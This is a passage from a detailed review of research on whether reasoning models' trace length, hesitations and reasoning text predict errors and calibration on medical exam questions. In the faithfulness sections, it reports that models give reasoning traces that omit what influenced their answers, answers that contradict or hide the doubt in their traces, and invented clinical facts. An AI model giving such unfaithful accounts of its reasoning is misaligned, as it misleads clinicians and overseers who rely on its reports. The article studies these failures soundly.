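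Smaller models adjust their output length even less. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that Rui and colleagues had trained to reason got 67.6% right on MedQA and 14.5% on MedXpertQA, but its outputs were only 17% longer on MedXpertQA, averaging 592 tokens compared with 504.

#### Several attempts at the same question

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, compared attempts at the same question, though in mathematics rather than medicine. They sampled many responses to each question from three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each response of length $L$, they calculated how far it was from the typical length of a correct response to that question:

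$$z = \frac{L - \mu_{\text{correct}}}{\sigma_{\text{correct}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{correct}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{correct}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct responses to a question. A $z$ of 2 means a response is two standard deviations longer than the average correct response to the same question, so $z$ adjusts for differences in length between questions.

They then grouped the questions by how often the model solved them. On easy questions, which the model got right more than 75% of the time, accuracy stayed high at almost every length and dipped slightly for very long responses. On hard questions, which it got right at most 25% of the time, accuracy was low at every length. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest when a response was about as long as a typical correct one or slightly shorter, and fell as responses got shorter or longer than that.

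An unusually long or unusually short attempt is thus a sign of a wrong answer on a question that the model can sometimes solve. This sign is hard to use in practice, because judging whether an attempt is unusually long for a particular question requires many other attempts at that question and knowledge of which were correct. A user who has many attempts can instead measure how much they agree, as semantic entropy does, without an answer key.

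The extra reasoning in longer attempts may itself cause wrong answers. When He and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model with a reward for brevity, accuracy rose on a notable share of the partly solvable questions as responses got shorter. They suggest that long responses add unnecessary steps that overturn correct reasoning. But training changes more than length, so this doesn't prove that shortening a given trace would have corrected its answer. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the same reward even lengthened responses later in training, mainly the incorrect ones.

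The medical version of this comparison would require few resources. A researcher could sample ten or more answers to each question and compare the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. He et al. do this during training to decide whether a question calls for more or less text. The repeated answers that Testoni and Calixto sampled for semantic entropy could be used for this comparison.

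### Wrong answers after short reasoning

Because accuracy falls among short responses, a rule that flags only long traces can miss wrong answers. Rui and colleagues found something similar on medical questions while developing AdaThink-Med, which trains a model to answer easy questions briefly and reason at length on hard ones.

Their measure of uncertainty comes from token probabilities. At each token they compute the entropy of the model's distribution over possible next tokens, and then they average the highest fifth of these values over the response. A question's difficulty score combines this uncertainty with correctness over $G$ sampled responses:

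$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} y_i\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\tilde{H}_i\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and $\tilde{H}_i$ is the uncertainty rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The factor of one half is their standard setting. If all responses are correct and as certain as possible, $D$ is 0. If all are correct but as uncertain as possible, $D$ is 0.5, and if all are wrong, $D$ is 1.

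They plotted response length against this score. Among correct responses, uncertainty rose with length, which is expected if the model writes more when it is less sure. Among wrong responses, difficulty was high at both short and long lengths, and uncertainty rose more sharply at the short end. Some wrong answers therefore follow short but uncertain reasoning, and a length threshold would not flag them.

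The formula gives wrong responses the highest difficulty score whatever their length, so their high difficulty is not a finding in itself. The uncertainty of the short ones is more informative. Rui and colleagues don't specify whether the plot shows the model before or after AdaThink-Med training. If it shows the model after training, the training itself shaped the pattern, since it rewarded short correct responses to easy questions and long wrong responses to hard ones.

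Even after that training, output length did not always increase with question difficulty. The AdaThink-Med version of Llama 3.1-8B averaged 36 tokens on MedQA, where it answered 67.0% of questions correctly, and 35 tokens on MedXpertQA, where it answered 16.2% correctly.

Uncertainty in the token probabilities also misses many wrong answers. More than a third of the wrong responses sampled when the length training began had low uncertainty (18.5% of all responses, compared with 30.8% that were wrong with high uncertainty). The study doesn't break these confident errors down by length, so we can't tell whether a long trace would have helped identify any of them. Trace length and token uncertainty may also overlap heavily as signals, as they did in Mallappa's test on mathematics problems.

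### A difficulty label built partly from length

A long response might still be a sign that a case is difficult, even if it is little help in judging the particular answer. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to label cases as easy, medium or hard without asking physicians to rate each one. The dataset turns 1,387 diagnostic cases into conversations between a simulated doctor and a simulated patient.

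Four reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 among them, answered every case six times. The researchers calculated three quantities for each case: the average number of reasoning steps $L$, the disagreement between the answers $H$, and a confidence score $C$, which averages how often an answer came up with the confidence the model stated for it. They rescaled each quantity to run from 0 to 1 over all the cases and combined them with equal weight:

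$$d = \frac{\tilde{L} + \tilde{H} + (1 - \tilde{C})}{3}$$

A clustering method then divided the scores into three groups. To check the labels, physicians rated 90 cases, 30 from each group, without seeing the labels or any model output. The majority of physicians agreed with the label in 80 cases (88.9%). None of the ten disagreements was between "easy" and "hard".

This is good evidence for the combined label but not for length, which is only one of its three parts. The other two, disagreement and confidence, overlap because both depend on how often the models repeat an answer. Suppose a case has rescaled values of 0.2 for length, 0.8 for disagreement and 0.3 for confidence. Its score is (0.2 + 0.8 + (1 − 0.3)) / 3 = 0.57. Doubling the length to 0.4 raises the score only to 0.63, so the case could well keep its label. Mohamed and colleagues don't report how well the label matches the physicians'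 ratings when it is computed without length or from length alone.

The rescaling may further reduce the effect of length on the labels. It sets the shortest case to 0 and the longest to 1, so one extreme case can leave the others with nearly equal values. If one case took 40 steps and the rest took between 4 and 8, the rest would have rescaled lengths of about 0.11 or less, and length would barely affect their labels.

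The researchers measured length by counting the steps in a numbered list, not by the length of a reasoning trace. The prompt told the models to be concise and to return this list with a short answer and a confidence value. Finally, the physicians judged how difficult a case was, not whether a model's answer was right, and an experienced clinician can recognise a hard case without knowing which of the models' answers are wrong.

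### Length, self-posed questions and "Wait" in a regression

Testoni and Calixto ran the most thorough medical test of these signs, using them to predict whether answers from their study's two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B, were right. They noticed that both models' traces often included "Wait..." or self-directed questions, and they suspected that a longer trace was also a sign of a wrong answer.

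From each response they extracted three numbers: the tokens in the reasoning trace ($x_1$), the questions the model asked itself ($x_2$) and the occurrences of "Wait" ($x_3$). These went into a linear formula for the chance that the answer is right:

$$f(x) = b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + w_3 x_3$$

To choose the intercept $b$ and the weights $w$, they used ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large weights:

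$$\sum_i \bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)^2 + \lambda\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2 + w_3^2)$$

As before, $y_i$ is the outcome, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty helps when inputs rise and fall together, as they do here, because a longer trace has room for more questions and more "Wait"s. Testoni and Calixto fitted the weights on 40% of the data and tested the formula on the other 60%, with the same mix of specialties in each part. They treated $f(x)$ as confidence and $1 - f(x)$ as uncertainty.

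On the common specialties, the formula clearly beat the token-probability scores and came close to semantic entropy for both models, on both AUROC and calibration. It used one answer per question, compared with ten for semantic entropy. Adding up the three normalised numbers without any fitting also beat the token-probability scores in most cases. Leaving out any of the three made the results worse.

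The good calibration is less impressive than the good AUROC. Ridge regression is fitted using the right answers, which makes its predictions match the model's accuracy on average, so a low calibration error on similar questions is expected. Semantic entropy and the token scores weren't fitted this way, so the AUROC is the fairer comparison. Testoni and Calixto also tried several other methods, including logistic regression, random forests and a small neural network, before choosing ridge regression, and they don't mention using a separate set of questions to choose.

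On the less common specialties, the method still worked for DeepSeek-R1-70B but brought little improvement for s1.1-32B. The weights give a hint of how much the signs depend on the model:

| | DeepSeek-R1-70B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.827 | 0.856 |
| Tokens in the trace | −0.093 | −0.153 |
| Self-posed questions | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Occurrences of "Wait" | −0.084 | +0.071 |

A negative weight means that a higher count lowers the predicted chance of a right answer. Longer traces lower that chance in both models, and the number of self-posed questions barely changes it. At a given length, traces with more "Wait"s were more often wrong in DeepSeek-R1-70B and more often right in s1.1-32B.

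The intercepts are close to the models' accuracy, which suggests that the inputs are measured in standard deviations from their averages. If so, for a trace that is two standard deviations longer than average and otherwise typical, the formula gives a 64% chance of a right answer for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 55% for s1.1-32B. If the trace also has two standard deviations more "Wait"s than average, the estimate falls to 47% for DeepSeek-R1-70B but rises to 69% for s1.1-32B. A clinician who had learned to distrust hesitation from DeepSeek-R1-70B would therefore be wrong to distrust it in s1.1-32B.

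One possible reason is that "Wait" can introduce a useful check or a pointless detour, and the two models may differ in how often it leads to each. Another is that the inputs overlap. When two inputs rise together, a regression can give one too much negative weight and compensate with a positive weight on the other. A logistic regression on the same data also gave "Wait" a negative weight for DeepSeek-R1-70B and a positive one for s1.1-32B, so the difference doesn't come from the ridge method alone. However, the published weights have no margins of error.

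The agreement on length does not show why length and errors are related. The regression compares answers to different questions, so it shows that long traces often accompany wrong answers, but not that a model's longer attempts at the same question are worse. This is enough for flagging doubtful answers if new questions resemble the old ones, but it would not justify choosing the answer with the shortest trace from several attempts at one question. Counting "Wait"s or questions in the trace also requires access to it. If a provider hides the trace but discloses the number of reasoning tokens, a user could still apply the length part.

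### Screening answers by length

A sign can be strongly associated with errors and still produce mostly false alarms, because right answers far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 7% are wrong, the error rate in the test by Moëll and colleagues. Suppose also that a length rule flags 75% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. These two flagging rates are invented, but they are near the rough estimates for the 5,000-character threshold. The rule would flag about 53 wrong answers and 186 right ones.

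| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as long | 52.5 | 186 | 238.5 | 22.0% |
| Not flagged | 17.5 | 744 | 761.5 | 2.3% |
| All answers | 70 | 930 | 1,000 | 7.0% |

A clinician who checked every flagged answer would review about 24% of all answers and see three-quarters of the 70 errors. Checking the same number at random would turn up only about 17. The rule therefore saves a good deal of work, even though nearly four out of five flags are false alarms. The 17 or 18 errors it misses may do more harm than they would without the rule if the clinician assumes that unflagged answers are safe.

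The second figure in the last column, 2.3%, depends heavily on the share of wrong answers that the rule catches, and seven errors are too few to estimate that share precisely. The range for five out of seven is 29% to 96%. If the rule caught 29% of wrong answers, 6.3% of the unflagged answers would be wrong, hardly better than the 7% without any rule, while if it caught 96%, 0.4% would be wrong.

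The model's overall error rate changes the result too. With the same flagging rates:

| Wrong answers overall | Wrong among flagged | Wrong among unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 13.5% | 1.3% |
| 7% | 22.0% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 48.4% | 7.2% |

The first row is close to the error rates that Okonkwo and colleagues found for 2026 models on MedQA. At that rate, only about one flag in seven would mark a wrong answer. On harder cases, as in the last row, almost half the flags would be correct, but an unflagged answer would be as likely to be wrong as the average answer in the original example.

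The flagging rates would probably change too. If harder cases lead to longer traces, more correct answers to them will exceed the threshold and be wrongly flagged. A fairer comparison would set a separate threshold for each kind of question and check whether length still finds errors that the model's stated confidence misses. None of the medical studies described here has tested that.

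## How the reasoning text relates to the certainty of the answer

A length rule uses only how much a model writes. The content of the trace could tell a clinician more, because it may name a second diagnosis or an objection that the model never resolved. Someone who sees only the final answer benefits from this only if the answer passes the doubt on. The trace and the answer can relate in three ways, shown here with an invented patient who has chest pain and breathlessness:

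| Relation | Trace | Answer the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Reported doubt | A clot in the lung fits best, but pneumonia fits too | "Probably a clot in the lung (60%), possibly pneumonia" |
| Hidden doubt | A clot in the lung fits best, but pneumonia fits too | "A clot in the lung" |
| Mismatch | A clot in the lung fits best | "Pneumonia" |

When the answer reports the doubt in the reasoning trace, the clinician knows to test for pneumonia as well. If the answer leaves the doubt out, nothing in it prompts that test. If the answer names a different disease from the trace, the clinician may treat the wrong one even though the trace named the right one.

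Doubt that a model expresses in its reasoning trace can also appear in its answer. In the tests by Yoon and colleagues, a model's stated confidence fell when the model considered an alternative in its trace and rose again when it ruled that alternative out. The answer can also omit the doubt. In the heart murmur case described earlier, DeepSeek-R1-70B's explanation left out an objection from its trace. No published study appears to have counted how often each happens on medical questions.

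### Seven wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1

Moëll and colleagues describe the traces behind all seven of DeepSeek-R1's errors on their 100 MedQA questions. Because the prompt asked for only a letter, the answers could not report any doubt. A reader of the answers alone would have seen seven letters that looked just like the 93 correct ones. Four of the cases show what the trace would have added:

| Case | Trace | Model's answer | Answer key |
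|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn with green vomit | Settled on a pancreas that had formed a ring around the bowel | B, bowel that never opened | Ring-shaped pancreas |
| Woman with respiratory failure after surgery | Leaned towards blood clots, then focused on scarring in an artery wall | C, pulmonary hypertension | Blood clots |
| Question about an enzyme | Did not settle whether its maximum rate was high or low | C, high maximum rate | Low maximum rate |
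| Infant with a heart murmur | Ruled out the drug indomethacin because of the infant's age | C, surgery | Indomethacin |

The newborn's case is the only one in which the model's answer did not match its reasoning trace. The baby was three weeks old and had green vomit, a sign of a blocked bowel, after a normal prenatal ultrasound. Duodenal atresia, in which the first part of the small bowel never opens into a tube, blocks the bowel completely and should cause symptoms well before three weeks. The baby's age and normal ultrasound fit better with an annular pancreas, in which pancreatic tissue grows around the bowel and narrows it. According to Moëll and colleagues, the model chose annular pancreas, option A, in its trace but then output B. They rate the error as high-risk because a delay in surgery can lead to a torn bowel and sepsis. A clinician would have needed the trace to notice the contradiction.

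However, their descriptions of this case conflict. Elsewhere they classify it as anchoring (fixing on a first diagnosis and discounting later evidence) and say that the model stuck to duodenal atresia. If so, the trace would have supported the wrong answer, and reading it might have reassured the clinician. Checking the model's published outputs could show which description is right. Cutting the trace just after it names option A and asking the model for its answer would also help. *MamaReason* (2026) distinguishes this kind of test from reading which diagnosis a saved clinical trace has already stated.

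Moëll and colleagues also give the woman with respiratory failure as an example of fixation on a first diagnosis. They say the model fixed on pulmonary hypertension caused by old clots and mistook scarring in the artery wall, an effect of the disease, for its cause. But their table of cases lists clots as both the correct answer and the model's first leaning, which would mean the model started with the right diagnosis and then dropped it. Two other passages give a third disease, inflamed blood vessels, as the missed diagnosis. If the table is right, this is a case of hidden doubt, because the model considered the right option and weighed the others in its trace, but the reader saw only "C".

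The enzyme question is a clearer example of hidden doubt. In its reasoning trace, the model correctly identified the enzyme as hexokinase and noted that it binds glucose tightly, but wavered over the maximum rate, the part it got wrong.

In the other four errors, which involved the infant, a blocked leg artery, a skin disease and a reaction to niacin, the model identified the patient's condition in its trace but chose the wrong treatment. Moëll and colleagues describe little doubt about the treatment in these traces, so a confidence level that matched the trace would have been high even though the answer was wrong. The traces would still have been useful because they contained claims that a clinician could check. For example, a paediatrician could reject in seconds the claim that a five-week-old is too old for indomethacin.

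One clinician reviewed these traces knowing the answers were wrong, and hindsight makes flaws easier to find. One mismatch in 100 answers is also compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 5%.

### Predicting correctness from the trace

A classifier, a small program trained to sort examples into groups, can check far more traces for signs of error than a clinician could read. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, presented at the EACL language-technology conference in March 2026, introduced the Reasoning Model Confidence estimation Benchmark for this purpose. It contains 347,496 traces from six open reasoning models from 2025 with 4 to 33 billion parameters. The questions cover medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general knowledge.

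The researchers marked every answer as right or wrong, then trained classifiers on traces from 10,000 questions, including 1,000 from MedQA. A classifier turns a trace into numbers and outputs a probability that the answer is right. Training adjusts its weights to move this probability towards 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The researchers did not change the reasoning models.

Some classifiers read the text of the trace. Others used the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it writes, or statistics on its token probabilities. Many of them worked on segments of the trace, which the researchers separated at words such as "wait" or "alternatively". They tested every method on about 52,000 questions from six other sets, one of them MedMCQA. The table gives averages over the six test sets and six models:

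| Source of the confidence | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| Token probabilities | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| Hidden states, linked in order | 0.653 | 0.150 |
| Text of the trace | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| Text of the trace and its division into segments | 0.670 | 0.148 |

A classifier using the reasoning text separated right from wrong answers better than the models' stated confidence did. This suggests that the traces contain signs of error that the stated confidence does not reflect, as we would expect if some doubt stays hidden. But a trace repeats much of the question, so the classifier may be learning which topics are hard without detecting any doubt. The researchers also stopped outputs at 4,096 tokens, so the classifier may be recognising failures from traces that end before reaching an answer.

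The main conclusion of *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* is that there is a persistent trade-off between AUROC and ECE. In early trials, classifiers tuned only for AUROC often had poor calibration, so the researchers chose the final versions by a combined score:

$$\text{score} = 0.6 \times \text{AUROC} + 0.4 \times (1 - \text{ECE})$$

The final results show little sign of a trade-off between ECE and AUROC. The method with the best ECE, 0.148, is practically the best on both measures, because its AUROC is only 0.002 below the highest and AUROCs varied by 0.03 to 0.04 between reasoning models. Its combined score, calculated from the averages in the table, is 0.743, compared with 0.739 for the method with the highest AUROC. More importantly, even the best AUROC is low. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86 in Testoni and Calixto's medical test,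 although on other questions and models. The benchmark left out repeated sampling, which semantic entropy requires, because it costs too much.

The clinical results are much worse, and probably unreliable. On MedMCQA, nearly all the methods had flat calibration curves, so high-confidence answers were right hardly more often than low-confidence ones. For Qwen3-8B, the text-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.519, barely above chance, and an ECE of 0.526. On MMLU-Pro, the same classifier had an AUROC of 0.760 and an ECE of 0.039.

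A faulty answer key could explain this difference. One method rated every MedMCQA answer from Qwen3-8B as correct and was right 28% of the time, so the model scored only about 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The same model scored about 79% on MMLU-Pro, where questions usually have ten options, and Rui and colleagues measured 72.3% on MedMCQA for the larger Qwen3-32B. If the key is wrong, no method could have predicted which answers the benchmark would count as correct.

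The problem also affects the overall averages, because each test set has equal weight. Without MedMCQA, the text classifier's average ECE for Qwen3-8B would fall from 0.16 to 0.09. MMLU-Pro can't replace the missing clinical result, because only 807 of its 11,987 questions in the benchmark are about health. The regression by Testoni and Calixto, which used only length and hesitation counts, therefore remains the better medical evidence that a trace can help predict errors.

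### Whether the trace produced the answer

A trace can help to predict errors without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. The training that DeepSeek describes did not reward traces for describing this accurately. The model has both the question and the trace as input when it writes its answer, so it may choose the option it would have chosen without the trace, or respond to a cue that is absent from the trace.

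Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. One definition, cited in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026), requires procedural soundness, causal relevance and completeness. Roughly, the steps must be sound and affect the answer, and the trace must include everything that influenced the answer.

Some tests of completeness add a hint to the question and check whether the trace mentions that the hint was used. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites faithfulness rates as low as 25% for a Claude model and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Those tests did not use medical questions, and a planted hint is an unusual influence on an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found some misleading traces on naturally worded questions, but describes them as rare.

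#### Removing steps from medical reasoning

The tests on medical questions mainly examine whether the reasoning causally affects the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, who removed reasoning steps one at a time and checked whether the model's answer changed. Only about 10% of steps changed the answer when removed individually, and removing a step improved the answer about as often as it worsened it.

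Deleting one step at a time underestimates how much the reasoning matters when several steps support the same answer. Suppose a trace gives two good reasons for a diagnosis. If the researcher deletes either one, the other still supports the answer, so both appear irrelevant, although deleting both might change the answer. The experiment was also small and used only multiple-choice questions.

#### Changing the patient's details

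In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on 14 models, using 200 questions from each of four medical sets. Only two of the models, HuatuoGPT-o1 (trained on medical reasoning) and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had reasoning training, and both were small, with 8 billion parameters. The researchers altered either the trace or the question in 30 ways, for example by deleting a step, changing "mild" to "severe", reversing a finding such as "reports fever", or changing the patient's age or sex.

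In one example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide as a drug that prevents acute mountain sickness. When the question changed to chronic mountain sickness, the model still discussed the acute form in its reasoning and gave the same answer.

The main measure is the share of altered questions for which the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer did not change. It averaged 72.9% over the 11 open models. The researchers had not saved the reasoning of the three commercial models. The full breakdown, partly calculated from the published shares, is:

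| After a change to the question | 11 open models | Model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the new detail, same answer | 72.9% | 50.9% |
| No mention of the new detail, different answer | 16.6% | 35.8% |
| New detail mentioned, same answer | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| New detail mentioned, different answer | 2.9% | 7.5% |

The 72.9% is hard to interpret. Two doctors checked 197 altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping the answer was usually reasonable. A trace that leaves out a new age may also be sound if age has no bearing on the question. The second row is more worrying because the answer changed but the trace didn't mention the altered detail. In the distilled model, this happened with more than a third of the altered questions. The check looked for particular words, so it could have missed traces that described the detail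 differently, but when a language model judged mentions by meaning, the 72.9% rose only to 74.3%.

Xu and colleagues then damaged the reasoning itself and let the models continue from there. Accuracy stayed at 60% for the distilled model and rose from 55% to 56% for HuatuoGPT-o1. However, the models still had the original question, so they may have repaired the damage or solved the question again.

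Both reasoning models also kept their original answer on 93% of questions after the researchers cut the trace short. The researchers made three cuts per question, keeping 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps, and counted the answer as kept if it was unchanged after at least one cut. This criterion is lenient, because a model that guessed at random among four options each time would reach 58% ($1 - 0.75^3$).

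In a third test, asking for step-by-step reasoning did not improve accuracy, but the test covered only the nine open direct-answer models. Reasoning models seem to gain something from their traces, as GPT-6 Sol did in Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's test. Xu and colleagues' claim that reasoning text is largely decorative is therefore well supported for small models on multiple-choice exams, but much less so for large reasoning models from 2026.

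### The trace as evidence of certainty

Xu and colleagues call reasoning text "decorative" when it does not determine the chosen option, and "unfaithful" when it also misdescribes what did. Decorative text can still help a reader find errors or judge how reliable an answer is. Their study did not test the text's effect on calibration.

The trace may matter more for stated confidence than for the answer. When Yoon and colleagues cut the alternatives from a model's traces, its accuracy on general-knowledge questions barely changed, but its calibration became much worse. If the same is true of medical questions, a trace could have almost no effect on the diagnosis and still make the confidence more accurate. Nobody appears to have tested this on medical questions.

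Doubt in a trace is therefore more useful to a clinician than certainty. An unresolved objection gives the clinician something specific to check, and checking it is worthwhile even if it played no part in the answer. A confident trace is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because a model can write a fluent argument for an option it would have chosen anyway. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* likewise concludes that traces are better for flagging unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) found that models reason inconsistently about clinically similar cases, so one well-argued trace does not show that the model would argue the same way about the next similar patient.

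All of this assumes that the clinician can see the trace. DeepSeek-R1 shows its trace, but Moëll and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI's o1 and o3 hid theirs. Where a provider shows only a summary, a clinician can act on an objection from the trace only if the summary includes it. Users of such a model can ask it to list the main alternative and the strongest objection in its answer. This can reveal doubts that would otherwise stay hidden, but the model writes the list separately, so it may differ from what the trace contained.

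## Confidence on unusual or incomplete cases

An exam question has a fixed answer and includes every finding needed to choose it. In a real case, a decisive finding may be missing, experts may disagree about what a finding means, or a familiar pattern may point to the wrong disease. A model that is well calibrated on exams stays calibrated on such cases only if its confidence falls along with its accuracy.

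Small changes to a question can sharply lower accuracy. PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* describes a test of six models on 68 exam questions with slightly altered answer options. Some models fell from 80% accuracy to 42%. The reported results cover only accuracy, but if one of these models had given 85% confidence both times, its overconfidence would have grown from 5 percentage points to 43.

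Newer models still have trouble with missing information. With reasoning on, most of GPT-6 Sol's errors on MetaMedQA were on questions where it should have chosen "I don't know".

### Questions that trigger a habit

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA (medical abstraction and reasoning corpus), a set of 100 multiple-choice questions. The questions were written to exploit the Einstellung effect, the tendency to stick to a method because it worked on similar problems before.

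Some questions pair a familiar cue with a fact that rules out the usual conclusion. For example, one patient takes a blood thinner, which medical texts often mention alongside brain bleeds, but this patient has no brain. Other questions leave out information a doctor would need before acting, or give a test result near the usual treatment cut-off in a context where it does not apply. In 53 of the 100 questions, one option is to seek more information.

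Kim and colleagues kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer it. Five other physicians then took the test with a two-hour limit. The models answered every question 15 times. The table gives the average for the physicians and the four best models.

| Test taker | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five physicians | – | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 52% |
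| DeepSeek-V3 | direct-answer | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | direct-answer | 50% |
| o1 | reasoning | 48% |

The physicians were significantly more accurate than each of the models. Training to reason made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored only two points higher than DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but answers directly.

When reasoning through a case, a model can invent a fact that makes a habitual step seem possible. One question involves a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. Doctors normally repeat a doubtful reading, and o1 chose to do so, claiming that special cuffs can measure blood pressure on the forehead. DeepSeek-R1 made the same claim in its reasoning trace, but no such cuffs exist.

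#### Confidence from 15 runs

Kim and colleagues measured confidence by agreement between the 15 runs, and also calculated a version based on entropy. To vary the runs, they changed the patient's age by up to ten days, which made no medical difference.

The four best models were all overconfident by this measure, and smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini were more so. But the method may exaggerate the problem, because Kim and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, which makes a model repeat its answers, and changed the age by only ten days. At a normal temperature, the same models would probably have given less consistent answers.

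For comparison, they tested the models on 254 clinical knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro. They plot the Brier scores for both sets on a chart and give no figures in the text, but they describe the scores on mARC-QA as strikingly worse. Part of that difference must come from lower accuracy. These hypothetical models show how much accuracy alone can do:

| Accuracy | Confidence in every answer | Brier score | Calibration |
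|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 0.13 | perfect |
| 52% | 52% | 0.25 | perfect |
| 52% | 100% | 0.48 | overconfident by 48 points |

The Brier score nearly doubles between the first two rows, although calibration is perfect in both. The study's plots comparing agreement directly with accuracy are therefore better evidence for overconfidence.

#### The questions most physicians missed

On 20 of the questions, at least three of the five physicians were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of these (correct in at least 11 of 15 runs), consistently wrong on eight, or 40% (correct in at most four runs), and mixed on three.

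The physicians averaged 36% on these 20 questions and 73% on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on the 20, almost the same as on the whole test. The questions that misled physicians were not especially hard for the model, so the cases doctors find tricky may not be the ones where the model's answers most need checking. Because there were only 20 questions, the 95% interval around the model's average is wide, from 32% to 70%.

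Kim and colleagues argue that the questions are sound because the model answered them consistently, and flawed questions should produce mixed answers. This argument is reasonable for ambiguous questions but not for mistakes in the answer key. If the key were wrong, a model that always gave the correct answer would be scored as consistently wrong. Kim and colleagues did inspect the eight questions that both the model and the physicians missed, and found no systematic flaw.

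### Rating how a finding changes a diagnosis

Script concordance tests examine how people revise a diagnosis when they learn something new. Medical schools used them long before anyone gave them to language models. Each item describes a patient, proposes a hypothesis and adds a finding. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, print an example about a 63-year-old woman with weakness on her left side:

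| Hypothesis | New finding |
|---|---|
| Brain abscess | Dental work one month ago |
| Stroke | Daily use of a vaginal oestrogen cream |
| Brain metastasis | Normal CT scan without contrast |

The examinee rates how each finding affects a hypothesis, from −2 (ruled out or almost ruled out) through 0 (no change) to +2 (certain or almost certain).

There is no single right answer. As Custers (2018), in *The script concordance test*, explains, the credit for a rating depends on how many members of an expert panel chose it. If $n_r$ experts chose rating $r$, the usual rule is

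$$\text{credit}(r) = \frac{n_r}{\max_s n_s}$$

where the denominator is the number who chose the most popular rating. Suppose that 10 of 20 experts choose 0, eight choose +1 and two choose −1. An examinee then gets full credit for 0, 0.8 for +1, 0.2 for −1 and nothing for −2 or +2.

#### Ten models on 750 items

McCoy and colleagues published the largest test of this kind for language models in *NEJM AI* in 2025. It has 750 items from ten datasets and includes results from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians for comparison. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists scores for five of the ten models. The preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, covered four models. A dash in the table means the source gives no score.

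| Model | Type | Score in *NEJM AI* | Score in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | reasoning | 67.8% | – |
| GPT-4o | direct-answer | 63.9% | 63.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | direct-answer | – | 58.8% |
| o1-preview | reasoning | 58.2% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 55.5% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | direct-answer | – | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | reasoning | 52.1% | – |

GPT-4o scored more than five points above o1-preview in both the preprint and the published study, the reverse of their usual order on medical tests. But o3 scored highest, so training a model to reason does not by itself lead to a low score.

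The models matched or beat medical students on several of the exams but scored below senior residents and attending physicians. The clinicians' results varied from exam to exam. On older tests that Lubarsky and colleagues analysed, medical students averaged 52% and 64% (two tests) and residents averaged 68–71% (three tests).

#### Too many strong ratings

According to PcMED Project, the reasoning models in particular overused strong, definitive ratings. Pittman, in *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*, quotes the paper's finding that they also underused the rating 0. In an interview for The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, McCoy said that about 30% of the items contained an irrelevant finding, and that the models treated it as significant roughly 90% of the time. He said the newer reasoning models were especially bad at this.

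Human experts use the ends of the scale sparingly. In Lubarsky and colleagues' three tests, panel members chose −2 or +2 for 18%, 24% and 32% of their answers, and 0 for 23–31%. A model that often chooses −2 or +2 will lose credit for that reason alone.

Overreacting to findings can also produce overconfidence in the ordinary sense. By Bayes' rule, a new finding multiplies the odds of a diagnosis by a likelihood ratio (LR), which measures how much more common the finding is in patients with the disease than in those without it:

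$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{LR}$$

An irrelevant finding has a likelihood ratio (LR) of 1, so it should not change the odds of a diagnosis. Suppose a diagnosis has a 30% chance of being right, or odds of 0.43. If a model treats three irrelevant findings as support, each with an LR of 2, the odds rise to 3.4 and the model's confidence rises to 77%, when it should have stayed at 30%. The errors could partly cancel if the model misread some of the findings as evidence against the diagnosis.

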